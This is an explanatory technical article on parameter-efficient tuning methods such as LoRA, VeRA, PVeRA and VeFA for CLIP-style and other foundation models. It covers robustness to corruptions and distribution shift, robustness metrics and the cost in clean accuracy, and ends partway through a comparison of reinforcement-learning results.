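# Few-shot, parameter-efficient tuning of foundation models for robustness under distribution shift, and its cost in clean accuracy

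## What is adapted, to what, and how robustness is measured

A foundation model is a large neural network pretrained on broad data, such as hundreds of millions of captioned web images, and reused for many tasks. Such a model often loses accuracy when its inputs differ from its training data, for example when the lens is out of focus, smoke from a surgical instrument fills the frame, or the object appears as a sketch. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Retraining the whole network for each new condition takes a great deal of computation and, in fields like surgery, expert labelling. Few-shot, parameter-efficient tuning requires less of both. An engineer freezes the pretrained network (the backbone), adds a very small set of trainable numbers, and fits only those on a few labelled examples. How much this improves robustness, and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary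 inputs, depends heavily on the tuning data and on how performance is measured.

### How a CLIP-style model classifies

Much of the research concerns vision-language models built like CLIP, which OpenAI researchers described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that turns text into vectors in the same space. Pretraining used batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs and adjusted both encoders to raise the cosine similarity of each true pair and lower that of every mismatched pair. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

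Classification reuses this matching ability. The user writes one sentence per class, usually from a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector wins. A softmax turns the similarities into probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\tau \cos(z_x, z_y))}{\sum_{y'} \exp(\tau \cos(z_x, z_{y'}))}$$

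Here $z_x$ is the image vector, $z_y$ is the vector of the prompt for class $y$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how sharply the model separates classes with nearly equal scores. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) gives CLIP's multiplier as 100. Rashid, Imam and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos*, multiply by the temperature as above, while Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues (2025), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, divide by it, so a multiplier of 100 is equivalent to a temperature of 0.01 in their notation.

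Suppose the classes are dog, cat and fox, and a photograph of a dog has cosine similarities of 0.27, 0.25 and 0.22 to the three prompts. Multiplied by 100, these become 27, 25 and 22, and the softmax yields probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. The model predicts "dog" with a high probability even though the raw similarities differ only in the second decimal. Now suppose that blurring the photograph moves the image vector slightly, lowering the dog similarity to 0.24 and leaving the other two unchanged. The probabilities become roughly 0.26 for dog, 0.71 for cat and 0.04 for fox, so the prediction changes to "cat". The tuning methods in this field are designed to prevent or undo such shifts in the image vector.

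The text encoder's outputs serve as the weights of a classifier, so the user can change the task by changing the sentences, without any training. This is the prompt interface, and using it without any labelled examples from the task is called zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, the template alone raised CLIP's accuracy by 1.3 points over bare class names, partly because a bare name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has separate classes for the bird and the machine called a crane). For surgical video, Rashid and colleagues use "an endoscopy video frame of" followed by the class name. The model can assign an image only to the classes that the user has listed.

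### Corruptions, natural shifts and attacks

A corruption changes the input but not its correct label. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 algorithmic corruptions, such as Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation photographs at five levels of severity. Researchers later built similar benchmarks for other fields, including MediMeta-C for medical images and Endo-C6 for endoscopic video.

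ImageNet-C is a less reliable test of generalisation for models trained on web-scale data than for classifiers trained only on ImageNet's curated photographs, to which blur and noise were new. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale training sets already contain plenty of blurred and badly compressed pictures, so a high ImageNet-C score for a model like CLIP may reflect exposure more than an ability to generalise. They measured the distance (FID) between the features of LAION, a large web dataset, and those of ImageNet-C at about 40, against about 70 for their own set of deliberately exotic distortions. They even suspect that such models were trained on every realistic corruption, which seems unlikely for cautery smoke inside an abdomen, but their objection is strong for plain noise and blur.

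Natural shifts come from images that people collected differently, with no pixels edited for the test. ImageNet has four much-used companions of this sort:

- ImageNet-V2: Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the original collection procedure as closely as they could and gathered 10,000 new photographs. Classifiers still lost roughly 11 to 14 points.
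- ImageNet-R: 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020).
- ImageNet-Sketch: sketch-like images that match the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
- ImageNet-A: 7,500 real images in 200 classes, which the researchers behind *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) kept because they fooled a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Despite the title, nobody altered these images, so they count as a natural shift.

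An adversarial example, by contrast, is an input that somebody has altered slightly and on purpose. The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$, within some permitted set $\Delta$, that does the most damage:

$$\hat{x} = x + \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}(h(x+\delta), y)$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss. The set $\Delta$ limits the size of the change, typically to at most 2/255 of the range of each pixel value. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back inside the bound. Hendrycks and Dietterich distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance on disturbances chosen without reference to the classifier, from adversarial robustness, which is worst-case performance on disturbances tailored to it.

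Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes, including corruptions and adversarial attacks, transferred little or not at all to natural shifts. Their models predate the widespread use of CLIP, so the finding may not fully apply to models like it. Even so, recovering accuracy on blurred images is not evidence that a method will do the same on sketches.

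### Measuring the loss

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unaltered test inputs. Write it $A$, and write $A_c$ for accuracy under corruption $c$, out of a set of $n$ corruptions. Then:

- Mean-C $= \frac{1}{n}\sum_c A_c$, the average accuracy under corruption.
- Worst-C $= \min_c A_c$, the accuracy on the most damaging corruption in the set.
- Clean-corrupted gap $= A - \text{Mean-C}$, in percentage points.
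- Relative robustness $= 1 - (A - \text{Mean-C})/A$, the fraction of clean accuracy that survives.

Mean corruption error (mCE) works with errors and needs a reference model. For each corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the model's error rates $E_{s,c}$ over the five severities $s$, and divide by the same sum for the reference:

$$\text{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{reference}}}$$

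The mCE is the average of $\text{CE}_c$ over all corruptions. Lower is better, 100% means as bad as the reference, and scores can exceed 100%. Dividing by the reference model's error keeps an intrinsically hard corruption from dominating the average, but it also makes the mCE depend on the choice of reference. Hendrycks and Dietterich used AlexNet, a network from 2012. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) used a CLIP model, so mCEs from the two papers are not comparable.

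An invented model, A, is tested on noise, blur and smoke, each at a single severity. Its error rates are 40%, 50% and 60%, and a reference model's are 50%, 80% and 80%. Dividing A's error rates by the reference model's gives corruption errors of 80%, 62.5% and 75%, which average to an mCE of 72.5%. A second invented model, B, is less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy drops less under corruption.

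| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy under noise | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy under blur | 50% | 48% |
| Accuracy under smoke | 40% | 43% |
| Mean-C | 50% | 47% |
| Worst-C | 40% | 43% |
| Clean-corrupted gap | 30 points | 13 points |
| mCE (lower is better) | 72.5% | 78.8% |
| Relative robustness | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Model A scores better on mean-C and mCE, while model B scores better on worst-C, the gap and relative robustness. Either model can therefore be called more robust on the basis of a respectable metric.

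Real models can score higher on relative robustness, the share of clean accuracy kept under corruption, while being less accurate on both clean and corrupted data. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Gu and colleagues (2023) tuned a model in 11 different ways to answer questions about images. On the GQA dataset, retraining all parameters gave 55.04% clean accuracy and 89.20% relative robustness against image corruptions, while one of the LoRA variants gave 52.05% and 91.15%. Multiplying each pair of figures gives an accuracy on corrupted images of about 49.1% for full retraining and 47.4% for LoRA. A model that guesses at random would have perfect relative robustness, because corruption wouldn't lower its accuracy. For much the same reason, Chen and colleagues left out the scores of methods whose clean performance was very low.

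Effective robustness tries to remove the confusion. More accurate models tend to do better under shift as well, so Taori and colleagues first fit a curve $\beta$ through many ordinary models, which predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, and then measure how far a given model $f$ lies above it:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f))$$

For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues had already found that a straight line fits well: new accuracy is about 1.11 times the original accuracy, minus 20.2 points. Imagine one model that scores 80% on ImageNet and 75% under shift, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The line predicts 68.6% for the first and 79.7% for the second. Their effective robustness is therefore +6.4 and −3.7 points, although the second model has the higher accuracy under shift. (Taori and colleagues fit their curve on a transformed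 scale, so their own method would give slightly different numbers.)

A method can raise effective robustness while lowering accuracy on both clean and shifted data, so high effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. In a test with neighbouring video frames, image classifiers trained against bounded attacks gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but among the ResNet-50 models, such training lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points on average. Taori and colleagues therefore also want a method to raise accuracy on the shifted data.

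They call that gain "relative robustness", which is not the ratio defined above. Rashid and colleagues use "robustness gap" for the amount by which a model's Mean-C exceeds that of a baseline model, so a larger gap in their tables is better. Below, both terms have the meanings given in the list above.

### Training a small part on a small sample

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is any method that trains a small share of a model's parameters or a few added ones. Some methods add a short sequence of trainable vectors, called a soft prompt, before the input. Others insert small extra layers (adapters) or update a sparse selection of the existing weights. LoRA adds the product of two small trained matrices to a frozen weight matrix, while VeRA freezes two random matrices and trains only two scaling vectors. The amount trained varies widely. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, it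 ranged from 2% of the parameters for a soft prompt to 17.72% for a set of LoRA modules, one per task. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adapted a robot-control model with two vectors, about 4,000 numbers in total, that rescale and shift its visual features.

During training, a CLIP-style classifier processes a labelled image much as it does in ordinary use. The image goes through the image encoder, the class prompts go through the text encoder, and the softmax gives each class a probability. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct class, and the optimiser changes only the trainable parameters to reduce it. Methods differ in where these parameters are. Rashid and colleagues tune the last layer of the image encoder. Imam and colleagues place LoRA in the image encoder's attention layers. Ghiasvand and colleagues add LoRA to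 the weight matrices of both encoders, so training changes the class vectors as well as the image vectors.

"Few-shot" has two meanings, and the number of labelled examples they imply can differ by orders of magnitude. In the stricter sense, a shot is one labelled example per class. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe the setting as typically fewer than 16 shots (their own main comparison uses 16), and the CLIP researchers tested from 1 to 128. In the looser sense, few-shot means training on a percentage of a training set. Imam and colleagues use 1 to 10%, and Rashid and colleagues use up to 16%. One of the endoscopy datasets in the latter study has 19,400 training clips, and 16% of those is 3,104. At 16 shots per class, that would be enough for 194 classes, while a ten-class task would need only 160 examples. A percentage is a sensible label budget for a hospital that has already labelled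 some of its archive, but results obtained this way are weak evidence of how well a method works with 16 images per class.

### Where the tuning examples come from

A gain in robustness also means different things depending on what the model saw during tuning.

In the clean-only regime, the engineer tunes on unaltered examples of the task and keeps every corrupted image for the test. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked users of ImageNet-C to work this way, Imam and colleagues made it a condition of using their medical benchmark, and Rashid and colleagues also follow it. Any improvement under smoke or blur is then a side effect of learning the task's labels and usual appearance, and is not guaranteed. In the CLIP paper, fitting a classifier on CLIP's features with the full ImageNet training set raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy across seven natural shifts fell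 slightly.

A second option is to tune on examples from the shifted condition. Li, Zhang and colleagues give their robot model one human demonstration per task under new visual conditions, such as a new camera angle, then test it in those conditions. This suits an operator who knows what has changed and can collect examples of it. The result measures how quickly a model learns a known condition, and it may not hold for other conditions. Hendrycks and Dietterich review earlier work which found that fine-tuning on one type of blur was not enough to generalise to other blurs.

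Adversarial tuning generates its own difficult examples. Ghiasvand and colleagues write the problem as a contest over the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$, with $W_0$ the frozen weights and $f$ the loss:

$$\min_{A,B} \max_{\delta \in \Delta} f(W_0 + BA, \delta)$$

Each round moves the perturbation $\delta$ in the direction that raises the loss, projects it back into the permitted set, and then updates $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. These images are made from the task's clean labelled examples, so the method needs more computation but no more labels. The tests use PGD and FGSM, a faster one-step attack, both of which also follow the gradient of the loss. A high score therefore shows resistance to attacks similar to those used in tuning. Robustness to smoke, blur and sketches has to be measured separately.

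## How LoRA and VeRA change a model

A linear layer in a neural network multiplies an input vector $x$ of $n$ numbers by a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, which gives an output $h = W_0x$ of $m$ numbers. Full fine-tuning adjusts all $mn$ entries of $W_0$. LoRA and VeRA keep $W_0$ fixed and add an update $\Delta W$, so the layer computes $h = W_0x + \Delta W x$. They differ in how they build $\Delta W$ and in how much of it training can change.

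### LoRA

LoRA writes the update as the product of two thin matrices:

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $B$ has $m$ rows and $r$ columns, so training adjusts $r(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. The rank $r$ is usually far smaller than $m$ or $n$. $A$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $B$ expands these to $m$ outputs. Hu and colleagues, who introduced the method for language models, hypothesized that the weight change a new task requires has a low rank. The standard form, given in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also multiplies $BA$ by a constant $\alpha/r$, which the formulas here leave out.

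Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$. The product $BA$ is then zero, and the model's outputs are exactly those of the pretrained model. Zeros in both matrices would have the same effect, but such a model could never learn. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$, that is, how fast the loss rises as each output rises. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B} = g\,(Ax)^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} = B^\top g\, x^\top$$

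While $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A is also zero, but the gradient for $B$ is not, because $Ax$ is not zero. The optimiser therefore updates only $B$ at the first step and both matrices after that. If $A$ also started at zero, both gradients would be zero and neither matrix would ever change. Although $W_0$ is frozen, gradients still pass back through it to trainable parts in earlier layers.

### VeRA

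LoRA may still train far more numbers than a task needs. Earlier work had estimated that 896 adjustable numbers, projected at random into the full set of weights, were enough for the language model RoBERTa-base to reach 90% of its fully tuned score. LoRA trained about 300,000 for the same model. Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, took this as a sign that there was room to cut. Their method keeps LoRA's two matrices but never trains them:

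$$h = W_0x + \Lambda_b B \Lambda_d A x$$

$A$ and $B$ are frozen random matrices shared by all adapted layers. Training adjusts only two vectors per layer, $d$ with $r$ numbers and $b$ with $m$ numbers. $\Lambda_d$ and $\Lambda_b$ are diagonal matrices with these vectors on the diagonal, so multiplying by them scales each entry. From right to left, $A$ mixes the inputs into $r$ random combinations, $d$ scales each combination, $B$ mixes the results into $m$ values, and $b$ scales each of those before they are added to the output.

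Take a layer with three inputs and two outputs, and a VeRA update of rank 2:

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&2\\0&1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad A=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad x=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that training has arrived at $d = (0.5,\ 1)$ and $b = (0.2,\ -0.1)$. The forward pass then runs as follows:

1. The frozen layer gives $W_0x = (3,\ 1)$.
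2. $A$ turns the input into $Ax = (-1,\ 3)$.
3. Scaling by $d$ gives $(-0.5,\ 3)$.
4. $B$ turns this into $(2.5,\ -4)$.
5. Scaling by $b$ gives $(0.5,\ 0.4)$.
6. The output is $h = (3,\ 1) + (0.5,\ 0.4) = (3.5,\ 1.4)$.

At the start of training $b$ is zero, so step 5 gives $(0, 0)$ and the layer returns $(3, 1)$, as it did before anyone added VeRA. The vector $d$ starts at the same non-zero value in every position, for the reason that $A$ does in LoRA. With $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the gradients are

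$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial b} = g \odot (B\Lambda_d A x), \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d} = (Ax) \odot (B^\top \Lambda_b\, g)$$

At step zero the gradient for $d$ vanishes and $b$ moves alone. If $d$ were also zero, neither would move.

Accuracy depended a good deal on the starting value of $d$ and the distribution of the random matrices. On RTE, a yes-or-no task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa-large reached 84.7% when $d$ started at $10^{-7}$ and only 60.3% when it started at 1. Drawing the matrix entries uniformly from 0 to 0.1 gave 53.1%, little better than guessing, compared with 82.6% for Kaiming initialisation, a standard scheme that centres the entries on zero and scales them to the size of the matrix. Sharing one pair of matrices across layers lowered accuracy very little. Separate pairs gave identical averages on two of four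 tasks and gains of 0.6 and 0.7 points on the other two.

### Merging, removing and storing an update

$\Delta W$ does not depend on the input, so an engineer can compute it once after training and add it to the frozen weights. In the example,

$$\Lambda_b B \Lambda_d A = \begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.2\\-0.1&0.2&0.1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_0 + \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1.1&0.1&2.2\\-0.1&1.2&-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

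Multiplying the merged matrix by $x$ gives $(3.5,\ 1.4)$ again. The merged layer has the same shape as the original and runs at the same speed. LoRA merges in the same way, with $BA$ as the update. Adapters that insert extra layers with a non-linear step between them can't be merged this way, and they slow the model down whenever it runs.

Subtracting the merged product restores $W_0$, apart from rounding error, and a saved copy of the original weights allows exact restoration. An operator can also leave the update unmerged and swap it in and out, so that one backbone in memory serves many tasks. Although the update is reversible, it may still change how the model behaves on other tasks while it is active.

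VeRA was designed mainly to reduce storage. Kopiczko and colleagues calculate that a rank-16 LoRA update for GPT-3 takes 288 MB, or 275 TB for a million personalised versions. A VeRA update stores only the trained vectors and the random seed used to generate $A$ and $B$. For RoBERTa-base at rank 16, this shrinks the update from 589,824 numbers to 18,816. VeRA saves proportionally much less memory during training, because the backbone still has to run. Tuning the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA at rank 64 took 21.7 GB of GPU memory with VeRA and 23.4 GB with LoRA. VeRA was also slightly slower, taking 578 minutes compared with 568 for LoRA.

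### Counting the trainable numbers

LoRA trains $r(m+n)$ parameters per layer and VeRA trains $m+r$. In tuning the surgical video model RobustEndoCLIP, Rashid and colleagues adapted only one layer, the final projection of the image encoder. For that layer, they report 720,896 trainable parameters with LoRA and 1,024 with VeRA, a ratio of 704.

They do not state the layer's dimensions or the rank, but one known width is enough to infer both. Their image encoder is a ResNet-50, which normally produces 2,048 pooled features, so $n = 2{,}048$. The two counts then give

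$$m + r = 1{,}024, \qquad r(m + 2{,}048) = 720{,}896$$

Replacing $m$ with $1{,}024 - r$ turns the second equation into $r(3{,}072 - r) = 720{,}896$, whose solutions are 256 and 2,816. The larger one would make $m$ negative. The rank must therefore be 256 and the output must have 768 dimensions:

- LoRA: $256 \times (2{,}048 + 768) = 720{,}896$
- VeRA: $768 + 256 = 1{,}024$

An independent source supports the inference. Rashid and colleagues started from SurgVLP, a model trained on narrated surgical lectures. *Learning Multi-modal Representations by Watching Hundreds of Surgical Video Lectures* (2023), which introduced SurgVLP, describes a ResNet-50 with its last layer replaced by a linear projection, and a shared image-text space with 768 dimensions.

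The ratio of 704 depends heavily on the choice of rank. For the same layer, whose full weight matrix has 1,572,864 entries, the counts are:

| Rank | LoRA | VeRA | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,816 | 769 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 22,528 | 776 | 29 |
| 256 | 720,896 | 1,024 | 704 |

A rank of 256 is ordinary for VeRA but very high for LoRA, which at that rank trains 46% as many numbers as the layer contains. Kopiczko and colleagues used rank 8 for LoRA and 256 for VeRA in their own image tests. With those ranks, LoRA would train 22 times as many numbers as VeRA here. Rashid and colleagues describe their comparison as one of "matched capacity", but only the rank matches. Storage hardly matters with one adapted layer, since LoRA's update takes about 2.9 MB and VeRA's about 4 KB at 32 bits per number. The better reason to use VeRA in this setting, which Rashid and colleagues also give, is that fewer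 free parameters should limit overfitting to a small sample.

### What VeRA cannot express at a given rank

At rank $r$, LoRA can produce any update matrix whose rank is at most $r$. VeRA can produce only a small subset of these. Return to the example and suppose that a task requires the first output to put more weight on the first input, with no other change. For these matrices, the first row of any VeRA update has the form

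$$b_1\,(d_1,\ \ d_2 - d_1,\ \ d_2)$$

VeRA can leave the weights on the third input unchanged only if $d_2 = 0$. It can then leave those on the second input unchanged only if $d_1 = 0$, which makes the whole update zero. Setting $b_1 = 0$ doesn't help, because it removes the first row of the update, including the change we want. LoRA can make this change at rank 1, with $A = (1,\ 0,\ 0)$ and $B = (1,\ 0)^\top$.

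VeRA restricts the update in two ways. First, every row of the update is a combination of the $r$ random rows of $A$, so any component of the input perpendicular to all of them doesn't affect the update's output. In the surgical layer, $A$ has 256 rows in a 2,048-dimensional space, which leaves 1,792 dimensions where the update has no effect. A rank-256 LoRA update has the same number, but training determines which ones, whereas in VeRA they depend on the random seed. Second, all the output rows share the vector $d$, and $b$ can only rescale each row or flip its sign, so training can't choose the mixture of random rows independently for each output.

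A higher rank lets VeRA's update reach more input directions, and each increase of one adds only one trainable number per layer. $A$ and $B$ don't have to be low-rank, because they don't need to be trained or stored. Once $A$ has as many independent rows as the input has dimensions, the update can reach every input direction, and the remaining limit is the number of trained values.

Kopiczko and colleagues tested this limit by fitting both kinds of update to random 10 × 10 matrices. The two did equally well with equal numbers of trainable parameters, but at very different ranks. For matrices of this size, LoRA has 40 trainable parameters at rank 2, while VeRA needs rank 30 to have as many. The test also favors VeRA, because a random target lacks the low-rank structure that LoRA relies on. The tie may therefore not hold for the weight changes that real tasks require.

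The two methods learn very different updates. After tuning at rank 64, the average cosine similarity between VeRA's and LoRA's weight changes was 0.002, compared with −0.00008 between LoRA's and random matrices. Kopiczko and colleagues take this as support for the idea that VeRA can approximate LoRA's weights. But a cosine of 0.002 means the updates are almost perpendicular, so it seems more likely that the methods reach similar scores through different weight changes.

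### How VeRA compared with LoRA in 2023

The VeRA paper's image experiment was few-shot in the strict sense, with 10 training images per class. Kopiczko and colleagues tuned two sizes of Vision Transformer (ViT), an image network built from attention layers. They adapted the query and value matrices, two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, and tested on ordinary images from the same four datasets. Scores are accuracies in per cent.

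| Model and method | Numbers trained | CIFAR100 | Food101 | Flowers102 | RESISC45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, classifier only | – | 77.7 | 86.1 | 98.4 | 67.2 |
| ViT-Base, full | 85.8 million | 86.5 | 90.8 | 98.9 | 78.9 |
| ViT-Base, LoRA | 294,900 | 85.9 | 89.9 | 98.8 | 77.7 |
| ViT-Base, VeRA | 24,600 | 84.8 | 89.0 | 99.0 | 77.0 |
| ViT-Large, classifier only | – | 79.4 | 76.5 | 98.9 | 67.8 |
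| ViT-Large, full | 303.3 million | 86.8 | 78.7 | 98.8 | 79.0 |
| ViT-Large, LoRA | 786,400 | 87.0 | 79.5 | 99.1 | 78.3 |
| ViT-Large, VeRA | 61,400 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 99.2 | 78.6 |

VeRA stayed within 1.1 points of LoRA in every comparison and was ahead on three of the four datasets with the larger model. Most of these gaps are small enough that they could easily be noise, and the table doesn't report variation across repeated runs. The parameter counts also leave out the classifier that every method had to train, which makes both methods look somewhat more efficient than they are. For 100 classes and 768 features, that classifier has about 77,000 parameters, three times as many as VeRA's vectors. A CLIP-style model doesn't need a separate classifier because its text vectors serve as one.

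To test rank scaling, Kopiczko and colleagues varied the rank from 1 to 1,024 for VeRA and from 1 to 64 for LoRA, and took the median of five runs per setting with RoBERTa-large on RTE. A high-rank VeRA with as many trainable parameters as a standard LoRA was 4 points more accurate, a good result on one small language task. With the smaller RoBERTa-base, LoRA scored 86.6% on the same task and VeRA 78.7%, but LoRA's score came from an earlier paper in which the model had first trained on a larger, related dataset, so the two figures aren't comparable.

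None of these experiments used corrupted or otherwise shifted images. The argument for VeRA in 2023 was that it matched LoRA's clean accuracy with about a tenth as many trained parameters.

### PVeRA: random variation during training

Fillioux, Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *PVeRA*, made the middle of the VeRA update probabilistic. In VeRA, the scaled vector $\Lambda_d A x$ is a fixed list of $r$ numbers for a given input. PVeRA doubles the number of rows in $A$ and the length of $d$, and uses the result as the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of $r$ normal distributions. During training it draws a sample and passes that on:

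$$z = \mu + \epsilon \odot \sigma, \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad h = W_0x + \Lambda_b B z$$

A Kullback-Leibler divergence term in the loss keeps the distributions close to a standard normal. The same image therefore produces a slightly different internal update each time the model processes it, which works much like data augmentation inside the network. Each layer trains $m + 2r$ numbers instead of $m + r$.

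In ordinary use, the model drops the noise and sets $z = \mu$, so the update is a fixed matrix and merges into $W_0$ as VeRA's does. An operator can also leave the sampling on, run the same image several times, and use the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. Confidence intervals for the predicted probability had an average width of 0.225 for wrong answers and 0.085 for right ones. Sampling rules out merging and multiplies the computation by the number of runs.

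Fillioux and colleagues compared the methods on VTAB-1k, a collection of 19 image classification datasets, each with 800 labelled images for training and 200 for validation. That is about 8 training images per class for the 100-class CIFAR-100 and 400 per class for a two-class dataset, so the benchmark is few-shot only for tasks with many classes. The backbone was DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels. PVeRA averaged 71.4% accuracy, against 70.5% for LoRA, 69.9% for VeRA and 57.0% for a classifier trained on DINOv2's unchanged features.

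Half of PVeRA's lead over VeRA comes from a single dataset, Clevr-Count, which tests counting objects in rendered scenes. PVeRA scored 71.5% on it and VeRA scored 58.1%. Across the other 18 datasets, PVeRA's average lead is about 0.8 points. PVeRA was ahead on 13 of the 19 datasets and behind on 5, so the improvement is probably real but modest.

The comparison between VeRA and LoRA in the same results is more revealing than the overall averages. VTAB-1k sorts its datasets into natural photographs, specialised images (medical and satellite pictures) and structured tasks such as counting objects or judging distance and orientation. Averaged over each group, the accuracies are:

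| Group | LoRA | VeRA |
|---|---|---|
| Natural (7 datasets) | 79.9% | 81.4% |
| Specialised (4) | 84.9% | 84.5% |
| Structured (8) | 55.0% | 52.7% |

VeRA did better where DINOv2's features already suited the task, and worse where the task needed information the features represented less directly. This is roughly as expected, because a small update in fixed random directions limits both overfitting and learning. The accuracy figures all come from each dataset's own test images, so they measure adaptation to new tasks, not accuracy under corruption.

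### VeFA: rescaling the features

Wang, Gu and Huang (2026), in *VeFA*, drop the random matrices altogether. Their method multiplies each input feature of a layer by a trained factor and then applies the frozen weights:

$$h = W_0(x + \lambda \odot x) = W_0(I + \Lambda)x$$

The vector $\lambda$ has one entry per input feature and starts at zero, so the model is again unchanged at the outset. After training, an engineer can merge the update by multiplying column $j$ of $W_0$ by $1 + \lambda_j$. (The robot-control model of Li, Zhang and colleagues, which rescales and shifts visual features, uses a related idea.) With $\lambda = (0.1,\ 0,\ -0.5)$, the example layer would become

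$$W_0(I+\Lambda) = \begin{pmatrix}1.1&0&1\\0&1&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

and would turn the same input into $(2.1,\ 1.5)$. Weights that were zero stay zero, because VeFA can strengthen, weaken or reverse what a feature already does but can't give it a new role. It trains $n$ numbers per layer. For RoBERTa-base that made 18,000 in total, against 43,000 for VeRA at rank 1,024. The surgical layer, with many more inputs than outputs, would reverse the order, with 2,048 numbers for VeFA and 1,024 for VeRA.

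Wang and colleagues designed VeFA to reduce forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before tuning. Every output of $W_0(I+\Lambda)$ is a combination of the columns of $W_0$, so tuning can't add output directions that the pretrained layer couldn't produce, whereas LoRA's $B$ can. Earlier research had linked these new directions, called intruder dimensions, to forgetting. In a simplified linear model, Wang and colleagues split the rise in loss on the pretraining data into a part from changes within the original output space and a part from intruder dimensions. VeFA makes the second part zero, but the first remains. Their upper bound on the first part grows with the square of the largest entry of $\lambda$, so a heavily rescaled model can still forget.

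The argument has a weak point, which Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge. A pretrained weight matrix usually has full rank. If it also has at least as many inputs as outputs, its columns span every possible output direction, so no update could be an intruder. Wang and colleagues therefore count only the directions that carry most of the matrix's weight, and the boundary between old and new directions depends on their cut-off.

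The image experiments compared VeFA with a rank-2 LoRA that trained four times as many parameters. Both methods were used to tune CLIP on seven datasets with 1, 4 and 16 examples per class. With 16 examples, average accuracy on the dataset used for tuning was 89.5% for VeFA, 88.3% for LoRA and 69.4% for untuned CLIP. When the model was tuned on Food101, LoRA lowered its accuracy on that dataset from 85.2% to 84.0%, while VeFA raised it to 87.8%.

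The paper's "robustness" score measures reuse across tasks. For a model tuned on dataset $a$ and tested on another dataset $b$, it is

$$R^{(b)} = \text{score of the tuned model on } b - \text{score of the untuned model on } b$$

A negative value means that tuning on one task has made the model worse at another. CLIP tuned on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, lost an average of 14.1 points on the other datasets with LoRA and 2.3 with VeFA. Averaged over all seven choices of tuning dataset, the change was −4.5 points for LoRA and −0.1 for VeFA. These results are strong evidence that VeFA causes less forgetting than LoRA, but they don't measure robustness to blur, noise or smoke.

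Intruder dimensions probably explain only part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues removed them from trained LoRA updates by projecting each update back onto the original output space, many of the results that had worsened on other tasks recovered, but not all. VeFA also trains fewer parameters than the LoRA it was compared with, and a more tightly constrained update may disturb the model less.

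### When a very small update learns nothing

A different kind of training has exposed the other side of this restraint. Yin and colleagues compared more than a dozen tuning methods for reinforcement learning on mathematics. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters writes several answers to each problem, a program checks the final result, and the model receives a reward of 1 or 0. After 1,024 training steps, the average scores on six sets of mathematics problems were:

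| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untuned model | 40.5% |
| VeRA | 40.7% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
| DoRA | 46.6% |

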